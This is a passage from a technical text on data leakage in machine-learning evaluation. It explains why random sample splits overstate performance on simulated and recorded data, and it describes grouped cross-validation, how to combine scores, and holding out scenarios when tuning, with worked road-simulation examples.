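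The contamination was also unusually strong. About 90% of the added windows lay inside a two-second stretch on which Shulman evaluated the networks, and the median distance to the nearest starting point was only 0.26 seconds. Even so, the average improvement was modest. Shulman drew the evaluation flights only once, so repeating the experiment with other flights would be more informative than running more seeds.

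### Two studies on simulated data

The evidence so far comes mostly from recordings, but Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used a simulation of a collapsing star. Their code solves equations for the exchange of energy and momentum between neutrinos and matter in every grid cell at every time step. They trained a network to replace this solver, using 2.74 million solver calls from one simulated collapse, then tested it on a new run of the same star at higher resolution.

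| Predicted quantity | R^2 on held-out data from the familiar run | R^2 on the new run |
|---|---|---|
| Electron fraction (electrons per proton or neutron) | 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Change in energy | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| Change in momentum | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.29 to 0.45 |

The score of 0.98 is for predictions of the electron fraction, which carried over to the new run fairly well, but predictions of the change in energy did not. Thümmler and Kuroda conclude that the network memorised the energy exchange of the training run instead of learning a relation that transfers.

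They describe the split of the familiar run in two ways. In the methods, they assign contiguous stretches of data at random, 90% to training and 10% to validation, to keep near-duplicates apart. In the results, they call the held-out scores optimistic because a random split of one highly correlated run leaks near-duplicate states. The descriptions are compatible if both refer to the split by stretches, which separates most immediate neighbours, as the ten-second blocks of road did in the previous section, but still puts data from the same collapse on both sides. If the scores came from a split by individual record, the leakage would be worse. Either way, the familiar-run scores measure performance within a single scenario.

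The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the new run differs from the old one in resolution as well as in how the simulation unfolds. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of familiar data and a change in the simulator's settings. A second run at the original resolution would have separated the two effects. R^2 also depends on how much the outcome varies in the test set. The energy of the matter didn't change at all in 59% of the logged steps and never changed by more than 0.03%, so a small absolute error can produce a very low R^2. The study is good evidence that a high score within one run may not carry over to another, but it does not measure how much of the loss is due to leakage.

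Thümmler and Kuroda added data by training on runs at two resolutions, but R^2 for energy on a held-out dense regime fell from -0.08 to -0.92. Even a network with an R^2 of 0.98 on single calls ended the simulation within two steps when its outputs became its next inputs.

Tiefenbacher, Bachmair and colleagues (2025), in *Excited-state nonadiabatic dynamics in explicit solvent using machine learned interatomic potentials*, used simulated data and came closer to a controlled comparison. They simulated furan, a small ring-shaped molecule, in water after it absorbs light. Their 46 trajectories contain 28,935 frames, mostly half a femtosecond apart, and a network predicts the energies and forces in each frame. They split the data once by random frame and once by trajectory, with 37 trajectories for training, 5 for validation and 4 for testing.

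They then varied how many frames they kept from each trajectory. Under the random split, the test error kept falling as they added frames, up to the full dataset. Under the trajectory split, it levelled off once they kept every third frame. Beyond that point, extra frames gave the network closer neighbours of the test frames but almost no new information about other trajectories.

To check which score was right, Tiefenbacher and colleagues tested all the networks on 66 new simulated trajectories with a different range of starting energies. The networks from the two splits performed similarly, so the lower test error under the random split did not reflect a better network. However, when they used the networks to run new simulations, the networks from the random split reproduced the molecule's behaviour somewhat better overall. They attribute this to training on frames from all 46 trajectories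 instead of 37.

### What governs the size of the gap

In the derivation, the gap came from differences between scenarios that no shared relation explains. The experiments show some of the conditions under which a model can exploit those differences.

The overstatement is larger when the training set contains very close relatives of the test items. In Han and Zhou's data, identical descriptions account for almost two thirds of the improvement from cells in the same publication. *A Comprehensive Benchmark for RNA 3D Structure-Function Modeling* (2025) found only small and inconsistent differences between random and similarity-based splits after removing redundant molecules from its datasets. Keeping the redundant molecules in one task made the difference much larger.

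Overlapping windows have a similar effect. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), each window of recorded sensor data contains 700 readings. Moving the window forward by 20 readings at a time instead of 2 lowered median precision on a random split by 0.042, and a step of 100 lowered it by 0.256. Larger steps also produce fewer training windows, so reduced overlap may not explain the whole drop.

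The gap also depends on which links between training and test samples the split removes. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a network that separates the colours of surfaces in an image from the lighting. The quality of the recovered surface colours was 17.65 decibels when frames were split at random, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 when the test scenes were entirely new. Splitting by time accounted for about a quarter of the total drop, and testing on new scenes accounted for the rest. Characters, materials and lighting persist throughout a scene, so later frames still resemble the training frames. The exact proportions are uncertain because the test frames differ between the three splits.

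*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) kept the model and data fixed and changed only the grouping. Its model predicts which lines of code will be removed sooner, and the score is the share of pairs that it puts in the right order. The score was 0.83 when the split kept each file together, about 0.75 when it kept each commit (a set of changes that a programmer saves at once) together, and 0.72 when the model had to predict forward in time. Lines from one commit often last for a similar time even when they are in different files, so a split by file leaves most of the leakage in place.

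The overstatement can be small. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) split 2,048 patches of satellite images either at random or by scene. The score was the probability that the model ranks a changed patch above an unchanged one. Over 30 repetitions, it averaged 0.913 for the random split and 0.903 for the split by scene. The random split scored higher in only 20 of the 30 repetitions, so a single comparison would have given the wrong direction a third of the time. Over the first five repetitions, the gap was larger, at 0.017.

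### Whether the best model changes

Developers often use test scores only to choose between models, and that choice would still be right if a random sample split overstated every model's performance by the same amount. On NAVSIM, the gaps between the four planners changed on the 7,941 shared scenes, though the planners were far enough apart to keep the same order. DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, and DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3.

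The ranking of models is less reliable when their scores are close and they differ in how much they can memorise. *Refnd* (2026) compared a neural network with a linear model for predicting how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) act against microbes. On a random split, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.065 higher for the network than for the linear model. The network's lead fell to 0.022 under a split that grouped similar peptides imperfectly. Under a stricter split, the linear model was slightly ahead on average over ten repetitions.

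Han and Zhou found that model rankings on random splits were reproducible but gave no useful guide to rankings on new publications or institutions. They trained seven models, all based on decision trees, on eleven random partitions and eleven partitions of each stricter kind. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation between two random partitions was 0.86. Between a random partition and one that held out whole publications, it was -0.21, and for whole institutions it was -0.25.

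Picking the wrong model on the basis of a random split adds more error when the models' scores are further apart. Of the thirteen models in Han and Zhou's benchmark, LightGBM had the lowest error on the random split. On new institutions, its error was only 0.045 percentage points above the best model's, because the scores were close together. On cells from later years, its error was 0.28 points above the best, and all six neural networks did better.

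## How information leaks between scenarios, and how to choose the unit to hold out

A scenario split keeps all the samples from a scenario on the same side, but information can still leak through links between scenarios. For example, two roads may come from the same random numbers, or two question templates may come from the same original question. Steps outside the split, such as scaling the inputs or deciding when to stop training, can also carry information from the test scenarios into the model.

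### Overlapping windows

If each window contains L readings and starts s readings after the previous one, neighbouring windows share (L - s)/L of their readings. In some runs of *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, L = 700 and s = 1, so the overlap is 99.86%. The paper requires the overlap to be reported with every random-split score, and treats such scores only as upper bounds.

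A scenario split removes this overlap only if the developer cuts each recording into windows separately. Suppose a script joins the 25 simulated drives into one long file and then moves a one-second window along it in steps of 0.2 seconds. At every join, four windows contain the end of one road and the start of the next. If one road is in the training set and the other is in the test set, these windows carry readings from one set into the other. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of machines that run until they fail, avoids this by dividing the raw signal into chunks, assigning the chunks to sets and only then cutting windows. For the road data, each chunk should be a whole drive.

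Information can leak between training and test data from the same recording even when their windows don't overlap. *NEUROTOKEN* (2026) audits the code of several programs that infer from brain recordings which speaker a person is listening to. One program cuts each trial into half-overlapping windows and uses the first 90% for training and the last 10% for testing, so windows at the boundary share half their readings. Another splits each continuous trial into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data. The audit identifies this split within trials as the second program's main leak, because every test window has the same speaker, story and session as windows in training.

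A gap between the sets has the same limit. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' signals, leaves 352 readings between blocks, twice the 176 that one example occupies. The sets therefore share no readings, but the split deliberately keeps the same patients and recordings on both sides, so it doesn't measure performance on new patients.

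### Exact and near duplicates

The UCR archive is a collection of 128 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for classifying time series. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced each dataset to its origin and found leakage between the standard training and test sets in 41 of them. In 17, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In the other 24, the two sets contain data from the same source, such as the same person, that should have been kept in only one set. Another 65 datasets lack the information needed to check for leakage, so 41 is a lower bound.

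In the Crop dataset, 2,753 of the 16,800 test series also appear in training. A standard classifier, MiniRocket, classified 99.2% of these correctly and 72.2% of the others. Its accuracy on the whole test set is therefore about 76.6%, which is 4.4 points higher than on the series that don't appear in training. Some of that difference may be because the repeated series are easier to classify.

The number of duplicates doesn't reliably predict how much they affect accuracy. In PowerCons, 37% of the test series have a copy in training, but the classifier still got 99.1% of the others right. In ElectricDevices, it got 36.5% of the copies right and 75.2% of the rest, because some identical series have different labels.

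Eight of the archive's datasets are synthetic. Swelam and colleagues say that the independence of such data must be "checked from how the examples were generated", and they did not judge these datasets by looking for shared patients or devices. ShapeletSim, for example, hides one of two shapes in random noise. If the program draws new noise for each series, every series is a separate scenario and a random split is sound. If it reuses a small stock of stored noise, series with the same noise must stay on the same side of the split. The class labels are the same in both cases, so finding out which one applies requires the program or its records.

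### Shared ancestry

GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics questions for testing language models. Its templates come from 100 questions in an older benchmark, GSM8K, and a program fills each template with new values to produce many versions of the question. Every original question has a basic template and a harder one, and 50 also have a third, even harder one, for a total of 250.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used these templates to study how precise a benchmark score is when its questions come from few sources. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation on some "pilot" templates and checked the resulting predictions on the others. Qiu did not train a model, but the pilot data served the same purpose as a training set, so the check was fair only if the pilot templates were unrelated to the others.

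Qiu first chose the pilot templates separately within each difficulty level, 15 from each of the first two and 10 from the third. No template was on both sides of the split, but templates from the same original question often were. The pilot covered roughly 35 original questions, and in 20 such splits, between 28 and 37 questions had templates on both sides. Chance alone explains this overlap, because if a question's basic template is in the pilot, its harder template has an 85% chance of being on the other side. The expected number of shared questions is about 34.

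Splitting by original question reduced the overlap to zero. For single attempts at a question, the estimated intraclass correlation hardly changed, from 0.73 to 0.74. For a score that counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, the estimate fell from 0.42 to 0.28. With ten questions from each of ten templates, the 95% intervals based on that estimate contained the true score 76% of the time, down from 80%.

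Leakage may not explain all of this change, because the clean pilot had only 15 original questions instead of about 35. When Qiu enlarged the pilot to 24 original questions, the estimate returned to 0.42. Still, the split by level had made the correction for the 16-attempt score look better than the clean split supports. For any benchmark made by altering seed items, Qiu recommends splitting by seed item.

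Synthetic data can be generated in several stages, and examples that a split separates at one stage may still share a source from an earlier one. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) started with 676 templates, each an abstract plan such as finding a company, retrieving its accounts and analysing them. A program turned these into 2,587 working traces, which are sequences of calls to software tools. Language models then wrote three questions for each trace, 7,761 in total.

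Ouajdi and colleagues kept the three questions from each trace together, which prevents a model from training on one wording of a task and being tested on another. But they don't report separating the traces by template, and each template has almost four traces on average. Their test score therefore measures performance on new traces, some of which may follow a plan that was also in the training set.

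### Reused maps, assets and noise seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so reusing a seed reproduces the same random numbers. Suppose the developer builds the 25 roads from five seeds, using each seed once per roughness class. Bumps double in height from one class to the next, so the class C road from seed 1 is the class B road from that seed with every height doubled.

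In a linear suspension model, the accelerations and the changes in tyre load also double, as long as the tyre stays on the ground. If the developer scales each window to the same variance, matching windows from the two roads become identical. A split by road could then put one in training and the other in the test set. This dataset has only five independent bump patterns, so the developer has to hold out whole seeds.

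A developer can also reuse a seed by accident. If they pick 25 seeds at random from 0 to 999, there is a 26% chance that at least two are the same. Using consecutive seeds avoids this.

Maps and other assets, such as models of vehicles and buildings, create similar links. A driving simulator may list "Town 3, rain" and "Town 3, night" as separate scenarios even though they have the same streets. Such links can be hard to see. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at a car manufacturer. One engineer's team had found recorded drives through the same location in different directions, which had the same content but looked different as images. A search for similar images could easily miss this kind of link.

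### Scaling and feature selection

Before training, developers usually subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If they compute these values from all 25 roads, the test roads influence the training inputs. The effect is often small, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answers and including the five test roads may change the averages only slightly.

Choosing features by how well they predict the answers is much riskier. Suppose the developer calculates 1,000 summary features for each drive, none of them really related to the tyre load, and keeps the one that correlates best with the road's average load. Across 25 roads, that feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.6 by chance. Having 1,250 windows does not reduce this figure, because the feature and the average load have only one value per road. If the developer used all 25 roads to choose the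 feature, some of this chance correlation will also appear in the five test roads. If the developer used only the 20 training roads, the expected correlation in the test roads is zero.

*NEUROTOKEN* found a real case of this in a program that used a filter to combine signals from different electrodes in a way that separated the classes. The program fitted the filter before splitting the data, so the filter had used the correct answers for the test windows. As Baygin and colleagues point out, splitting the data afterwards cannot remove information that a fitted step has already used. The remedy is to fit every such step on the training scenarios and apply it unchanged to the others.

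### Early stopping on test scenarios

Developers often stop training when the error on the validation set stops falling. If the validation windows come from the test roads, the developer will stop at a point that suits those roads, and the test score will be too favourable even though the model never trained on data from them. Shulman identified this risk in the exploratory drone experiment and removed it from the final one.

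Repeated splitting has a similar effect, because after a few rounds every scenario has influenced some decision about the model. One practitioner whom Babu and colleagues interviewed attributed leakage to constant re-splitting, which left no valid test data. Another recommended a fixed evaluation set from completely different locations.

Validation data can also be too similar to the training data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, used recorded motorway traffic and held out whole locations for testing. For validation, they took 20% of the samples from the remaining locations, without describing any separation by location. The test locations are still unseen, so the test score is evidence about new places. But the validation score may favour a model that is good at familiar places, so the developer may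 choose a worse model than the data allows. *Refnd* avoids this problem by applying the same splitting procedure twice, first to set aside the test data, then to separate validation from training.

### Choosing the level to hold out

Synthetic data usually has a hierarchy of sources. The table gives the levels for the road data with five seeds and for the tool-use questions of Ouajdi and colleagues.

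| Level | Road data | Tool-use questions | What is new if the developer holds out this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | One-second window | One question | Another moment of a known drive, or another wording of a known task |
| Run | One drive | One trace | Another drive on a known road, or another execution of a known plan |
| Scenario | One road profile | One template | A road or a plan |
| Family of scenarios | All roads from one seed | All templates for one field, such as finance | A pattern of bumps, or a field |
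| Generator | The vehicle simulator | The whole question-writing pipeline | The way the data is produced |

The split has to match the prediction target, so the developer should hold out the highest level that will be new when the model is in use. Swelam and colleagues judge the UCR datasets by the unit that a deployed model would face. They require new people in the test set for a dataset where the task is to recognise hand movements, and new recordings of the same people where the task is to tell known people apart.

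Holding out a higher-level unit than necessary tests a different kind of generalisation. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, splitting by software project gave the lowest scores. Those scores measure performance on projects the model has never seen, whereas the paper focused mainly on predicting later events in known projects.

### When samples share several sources

The levels do not always nest neatly. A simulated street scene may share its map with some scenes and its vehicle models with others. The developer can build the groups as follows:

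1. List the sources of each scenario, such as its seed, map, vehicle models and parent question.
2. Cross out the sources that the model will meet again in use.
3. Link any two scenarios that share one of the remaining sources.
4. Put all scenarios that a chain of links connects into one group, known in graph theory as a connected component.

Step 2 matters for the 25 roads generated from five seeds. Linking roads that share either a seed or a roughness class would join all 25 into one group. Customers' roads will come from the same five classes, so the developer should cross out roughness class and link by seed alone, which leaves five groups of five roads.

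Sometimes both sources really will be new. Take eight street scenes with four maps and five sets of vehicle models:

| Scene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | A | A | B | B | C | C | D | D |
| Vehicle set | p | q | q | r | r | s | s | t |

Scene 1 shares a map with scene 2, which shares a vehicle set with scene 3, and so on to scene 8. Although scenes 1 and 8 have nothing in common, this chain puts all eight in one group, so no split is possible.

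Larger datasets have the same problem if the generator mixes sources freely. If 200 scenes each use one of 50 maps and one of 50 vehicle sets, chosen at random, all 200 will fall into a single group more than nine times out of ten.

One remedy is to split the chain where few scenes link the two sides, and discard those scenes. For example, the developer could test on scenes 7 and 8, which use map D and vehicle sets s and t. Scene 6 is the only other scene that uses any of these. Discarding it removes one scene in eight and leaves scenes 1 to 5 for training, with no map or vehicle set in common with the test scenes.

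A developer with access to the generator can instead simulate scene 6 again with vehicle set p, which removes the link and keeps the training set at six scenes. For a new dataset, it is simpler to divide the maps and vehicle sets between training and testing before generating any scenes.

If the generator is no longer available and breaking the chain of linked scenes would remove most of the data, the remaining option is to make a narrower claim. Linking scenes by map alone gives four groups, and holding one out tests performance on a new map, though its vehicle models may also appear in the training data.

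### When the sources are unknown

If a dataset has no record of its sources, the developer has to infer the groups from how similar the samples are. *Refnd* does this for biological data, where related molecules often descend from a common ancestor. Given a distance measure and a threshold τ, it links any two samples whose distance is below τ, and it can assign whole connected components to training or testing. Comparing every pair of n samples takes time proportional to n^2, so the program can instead use an approximate search that takes about n log n steps.

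Chains of links are common in such data, because each sample may resemble the next while the two ends are quite different. *Refnd* can therefore divide large components into communities, which are clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. It assigns whole communities to training or testing, then deletes any training sample still linked to a test sample.

The experiment with 11,059 antimicrobial peptides used this option, linking any two peptides whose sequences were more than 50% identical. The deletions removed roughly a fifth of the data, leaving about 8,870 peptides on average in the training, validation and test sets combined. For a fair comparison, the study reduced the training sets of the other splits to the same size. The correlation between predicted and measured potency for the neural network was 0.664 on a random split and 0.505 on the stricter one.

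One random split gives more direct evidence that close relatives in the training set raised the network's score. Of its test peptides, 1,494 had a training peptide at least 80% identical, and only 231 had no training peptide more than 50% identical. The network's correlation was 0.729 for the first group and 0.498 for the second. The two groups may differ in other ways too, but 0.498 is close to the score on the stricter split.

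τ determines how different the test data is from the training data. *Refnd* recommends collecting a sample of the cases the model will be used on and measuring how far each is from its nearest training sample. The developer then sets τ so that the test set has about the same distribution of distances. A stricter threshold would make the test harder than the real task, and a looser one would leave related samples in both the training and test sets.

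Grouping by similarity can still separate related data or join unrelated data. It would probably put the drives through one location in opposite directions into different groups, and it might group two smooth roads that come from unrelated seeds. The approximate search also misses some similar pairs, so a few test peptides still had close relatives in training. When the generator's records exist, they are a better basis for grouping synthetic data.

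### A score with a stated limit

Integrated assessment models are simulators that project energy use and emissions from assumptions about population, the economy, technology and policy. A run can take hours. In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained faster substitutes on 1,120 scenarios from 15 families of these simulators. In their dataset, a scenario is one simulator's run of one set of assumptions. Each scenario contains a separate time series for each region, with an average of 21 series per scenario and 23,462 across the dataset.

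They split the data by series, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. This kept all the time steps of a series together, but related series could end up in different splits. For 98% of the 866 scenarios in the test set, another region of the same scenario was in training or validation. This is almost inevitable, since 20 other regions will hardly ever all end up in a test set that contains only one in ten series. For 57% of the test scenarios, training or validation also contained a scenario with the same name from a different simulator, often with nearly identical assumptions.

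The three models had R^2 values of 0.975, 0.971 and 0.985 on the test series. Shin and colleagues state that these scores apply to held-out regions of scenarios, most of which were partly included in training. They call performance on entirely new scenarios "a different and harder test" and leave it to future work.

They also measured how much some of the relatives helped. R^2 was between 0.004 and 0.015 higher for test series with a same-name scenario in training or validation than for those without one. They regard these gaps as upper bounds because the two sets of series also differ in their mix of regions and simulators, but those differences could make the gaps smaller than the true effect as well as larger.

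Shin and colleagues could not make the most important comparison, because only 21 test scenarios had no other region in training or validation, too few to show how much those other regions contribute to the scores. They conclude that the scores reflect the scenarios' inputs rather than related data, but their evidence supports this only for same-name runs and for each scenario's worldwide total. A direct test would keep all regions of a scenario in the same split, and would also keep scenarios with the same name together if the substitutes are meant for new sets of assumptions.

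### Checking a split

The most reliable check uses provenance records, which list where each sample came from. The generator can save the run, template or map, parent item, asset names and every seed with each sample. A short script then lists the sources that appear on both sides of the split. In Qiu's first split, a column with the number of the original GSM8K question would have revealed the overlap. The 65 unclear datasets in the UCR archive lack such records, so nobody can now tell whether their test sets are independent.

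Searching for duplicates does not require records. Swelam and colleagues first replaced all missing values with one fixed value, so that identical gaps would match. They then computed a hash, a short code derived from the exact values, for every series and looked for matches between the training and test sets. This method finds only exact copies, because a difference in the last decimal place is enough to change a hash.

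To find near duplicates, the developer can measure the distance from each test sample to its nearest training sample and inspect the closest pairs. Practitioners in the study by Babu and colleagues do this for images by comparing features from a pretrained network, and they also group images by GPS position. The comparison has to allow for how the generator alters its sources. For example, the road with doubled heights would have a different hash from the original, but dividing each profile by its standard deviation would make the two match, apart from rounding.

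Another check is to train a classifier to identify the scenario. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* uses this check to test whether patients can be recognised from a recording left out of training, and compares the result with chance. For the 25 roads, the developer could train the classifier on one drive per road and test it on a second drive. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time, but 20% is a better baseline because each roughness class has five roads, so a classifier that recognised only the class would be right about that often. Accuracy much higher than 20% means that the inputs identify individual roads, and that a random sample split is unsafe if the model is meant for new roads. It doesn't prove that the load estimator uses this information, and low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak.

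The same method can test for links between scenarios if the classifier predicts a suspected common source instead. The developer trains it to predict the seed or map of each training road, then applies it to the test roads. If it predicts their sources correctly more often than chance, the training and test roads are related in a way that a model could use.

Baygin and colleagues list another warning sign, accuracy above chance after the correct answers are replaced with random ones. For grouped data, the developer should swap the answers between whole roads, so that each road's accelerations are paired with another road's tyre loads. The accelerations then have no useful relation to the loads. In the example with an intraclass correlation of 0.75, a model that identifies roads would still get an R^2 of about 0.74 on a random split of samples, but about zero on a clean scenario split. A clearly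 positive score on the scenario split would point to a fault in the pipeline, such as feature selection on all the data. This check doesn't detect shared ancestry, because the swap also breaks the link between related roads and their related answers.

Finally, the developer can compare scores as the groups get larger. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* recommends looking for a steep fall in score, which is what revealed its own leak between files. With the road data, the developer could split by ten-second block, then by road, then by seed. A large fall from the road split to the seed split would suggest that roads from the same seed are not separate scenarios, provided that the test roads are equally difficult and the training sets are the same size.

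## Grouped cross-validation and model selection

If the developer tests on a single held-out set of five of the 25 roads, the score depends heavily on which five are chosen. Grouped cross-validation instead puts each road in the test set in turn. It can also help the developer choose between models, but getting an unbiased score for the chosen model then requires a second layer of splitting.

### The procedure step by step

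The developer first picks K, the number of parts, or folds, into which to divide the data.

1. Label every sample with its group, which here is its road.
2. Assign whole groups to the K folds.
3. Set one fold aside. Fit all the preprocessing, such as scaling and feature selection, on the other folds, and train the model on them.
4. Apply the fitted preprocessing unchanged to the fold set aside, and record the model's predictions for it.
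5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from scratch until every fold has been the test fold once.
6. Combine the results from the K folds into one figure.

Suppose the 25 roads include five from each roughness class, with roads 1 to 5 in class A, 6 to 10 in class B and so on. The model is the load estimator that has learned how acceleration relates to load, with an expected squared error of about 2.05 on new roads. Five folds might give these illustrative results:

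| Fold | Test roads (250 windows) | Training data | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 | other 20 roads, 1,000 windows | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 | other 20 roads, 1,000 windows | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 | other 20 roads, 1,000 windows | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 | other 20 roads, 1,000 windows | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | other 20 roads, 1,000 windows | 2.1 |

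The average is 2.06. A developer who had run only one of these splits could have reported anything from 1.4 to 2.9.

The average describes the training procedure, not any one of the five models. The developer would normally train a sixth model on all 25 roads and use that one. Its error should be slightly lower than the average, because it learns from more roads. In this example, the expected error falls only from 2.05 to 2.04, but the difference can be larger for models that still improve with each new scenario.

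Refitting the preprocessing in step 3 is easy to forget. The *Cross-validation* chapter of the user guide for scikit-learn, a Python library, recommends a Pipeline, which joins the preprocessing to the model so that the library refits both in every fold.

Splitting by group does not prevent leakage from a feature calculated using the test outcomes. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, simulated 40 people with three measurements each and divided them into five folds by person. Models had to tell cases from controls and were scored on the probability of ranking a case above a control, where 0.5 is chance. With predictors that were mostly noise, the score was 0.54. Adding each person's average outcome, calculated from the whole dataset, as a feature raised the score to 0.92 with the same folds.

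### Four ways to form the folds

| Variant | scikit-learn function | Models to train for 25 roads | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one group out | LeaveOneGroupOut | 25 | Few scenarios, or an interest in each one's score |
| K folds of groups | GroupKFold | K | Many scenarios, or a model that is slow to train |
| K folds with balanced classes | StratifiedGroupKFold | K | Classes spread unevenly over the scenarios |
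| Repeated random group holdout | GroupShuffleSplit | One per repetition | A free choice of test size and number of repetitions |

Leaving out one road at a time trains each model on 24 roads, close to the final model's 25, but this doesn't always make the estimate more reliable. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 small datasets of 80 independent samples and compared leaving out one sample at a time with ten-fold cross-validation. For a decision tree, the accuracy estimate varied more between datasets when they left out single samples (a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points, against 7.5 with ten folds). For a linear classifier, it varied slightly less (5.5 against 6.0), but leaving out single samples took eight times as many fits.

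GroupKFold needs at least as many groups as folds. According to the user guide, it tries by default to put the same number of samples in each fold, but with shuffling on it equalises the number of groups per fold, whatever their sizes. Its reference page, scikit-learn's *GroupKFold*, instead attributes the equal sample counts to the shuffled version. The user guide is more detailed on this point, but a developer with scenarios of very different sizes should count the samples in each fold.

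Balancing classes matters more when splitting by scenario than by sample, because each fold contains few scenarios. If the developer assigns the 25 roads to folds at random, a fold of five has a 29% chance of containing no class E road and only a 6% chance of containing one road from each class. StratifiedGroupKFold assigns each group in turn to the fold that keeps the class proportions most even. Tyre load is a number rather than a class, so the developer would use the roughness class as the label when making the folds. According to the scikit-learn documentation, stratification also makes the folds more alike, so the spread of their scores can understate the uncertainty.

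GroupShuffleSplit draws each test set independently of the others. With five repetitions and five test roads in each, each of the 25 roads has a 33% chance of never being tested, so the score would leave out about eight of them. Twenty repetitions reduce that chance to about 1%. Testing every possible set of five roads would take 53,130 fits.

The library's simpler functions ignore groups, and their results can depend on the order of the rows. By default, train_test_split shuffles individual samples, and it cannot keep groups together. With five folds and a numerical outcome, cross_val_score cuts the file into five consecutive blocks without shuffling. If the file lists the windows road by road, each block contains five whole roads, and the developer accidentally gets a scenario split. If the roads are also sorted by roughness, each block is an entire class, so one of the five models trains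 on classes A to D and is tested only on class E. If someone has shuffled the rows beforehand, the same code produces a random sample split.

### Pooling samples or averaging scenarios

Step 6 leaves open how to combine the results. Let L_sj be the loss on window j of road s, n_s the number of windows from that road, G the number of roads and N the total number of windows. The two usual choices are

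pooled error = (1/N) × the sum of L_sj over all windows,

error per scenario = (1/G) × the sum over roads of (1/n_s) × the sum of L_sj over that road's windows.

The pooled error and the error per scenario are equal when every road has the same number of windows. If the simulated car crosses the five class E roads at 5 metres per second instead of 20, each of those roads produces 200 windows, and together they supply half of the 2,000 windows. If the squared error is 8 on those roads and 2 on the other twenty, the pooled error is 5.0 and the error per scenario is 3.2.

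The pooled figure is the error for a randomly chosen second of simulated driving, and the other figure is the error for a randomly chosen road. In a synthetic dataset, the developer chooses n_s, perhaps for convenience, so neither figure necessarily reflects how customers drive. If customers will spend 2% of their time on class E roads, the developer can weight the errors accordingly: 0.02 × 8 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.12.

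Baygin and colleagues advise reporting both versions when group sizes differ, along with the score for each group. In one of their constructed examples, a model reaches 89%, 80% and 61% accuracy when each of three hospitals is held out in turn. The pooled accuracy of 76.7% does not show that one hospital is much harder than the others.

For scores that are not simple averages over samples, how the developer combines results across scenarios matters even when all scenarios are the same size. For example, identical predictions from the estimator with an error of 2.05 give different values of R^2 depending on how they are grouped. R^2 is about 0.47 if the developer pools all 25 roads, because the loads vary a lot from road to road. Within one fold of five roads, the loads vary a little less, and R^2 is roughly 0.40. Within a single road, the only variation left is noise between windows, which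 this estimator can't predict, and R^2 is about -1.1.

The scikit-learn documentation advises against using pooled predictions to measure generalisation because they come from different models, whereas Baygin and colleagues prefer pooled results because readers can recompute them from the raw counts. The disagreement is harmless for squared error or accuracy, because pooling gives the same result as averaging the fold scores weighted by fold size. The warning matters more for scores based on ranking or correlation, because one fold's model may give systematically higher outputs than another's, and pooling then mixes the two scales.

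A single unusual scenario can also influence the summary error. In *Machine Learning-Based Path Loss Modeling with Simplified Features*, Ethier and Châteauvert (2024) predicted how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver. They used recorded measurements from six British towns and cities, training on five and testing on the sixth in rotation. A network given only the distance and frequency had errors between 10.7 and 12.3 decibels in five places and 17.5 in Boston, England. Its mean error across the six was 12.4 decibels and its median 11.6. Adding the total depth of obstacles along the signal's path lowered the mean by 5.0 decibels but the median by only 4.3, because Boston improved far more than anywhere else. The paper labels its summary row as a median, but the values for the trained models are means. Only the values for the two standard formulas used for comparison are medians.

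### A class found in only one scenario

Suppose the developer also wants to detect a worn damper, and has simulated one on road 7 only. Holding out road 7 leaves no worn dampers in training, as with a road class that has only one road. In every other fold, the test data has no worn dampers to detect. The detection rate pooled across folds is therefore zero because of the design, however easy or hard worn dampers are to detect on a new road.

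With K folds, a class can appear in every fold only if it occurs in at least K groups, however many samples it has. If worn dampers were simulated on fewer than K roads, no assignment of roads to folds can put them in every fold. In folds without the class, some scores are undefined and some software stops with an error. The developer should simulate worn dampers on more roads, ideally on all of them so that the fault doesn't identify the road. If the generator is no longer available, any claim about new roads should exclude worn dampers.

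### Why tuning must also hold out scenarios

Most models have hyperparameters, settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. Developers usually choose them by training several candidates and keeping the one with the lowest error on validation data. If the validation data is a random sample of windows, this method favours candidates that memorise roads.

One candidate load estimator uses only the general relation between acceleration and load. Another finds the training road with the most similar acceleration and predicts that road's average load. This example assumes that the part of the load explained by the relation is the same for roads with similar acceleration, and that the unexplained variance is one unit between roads and one unit within them.

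| Estimator | Expected error, random validation windows | Expected error, validation on new roads |
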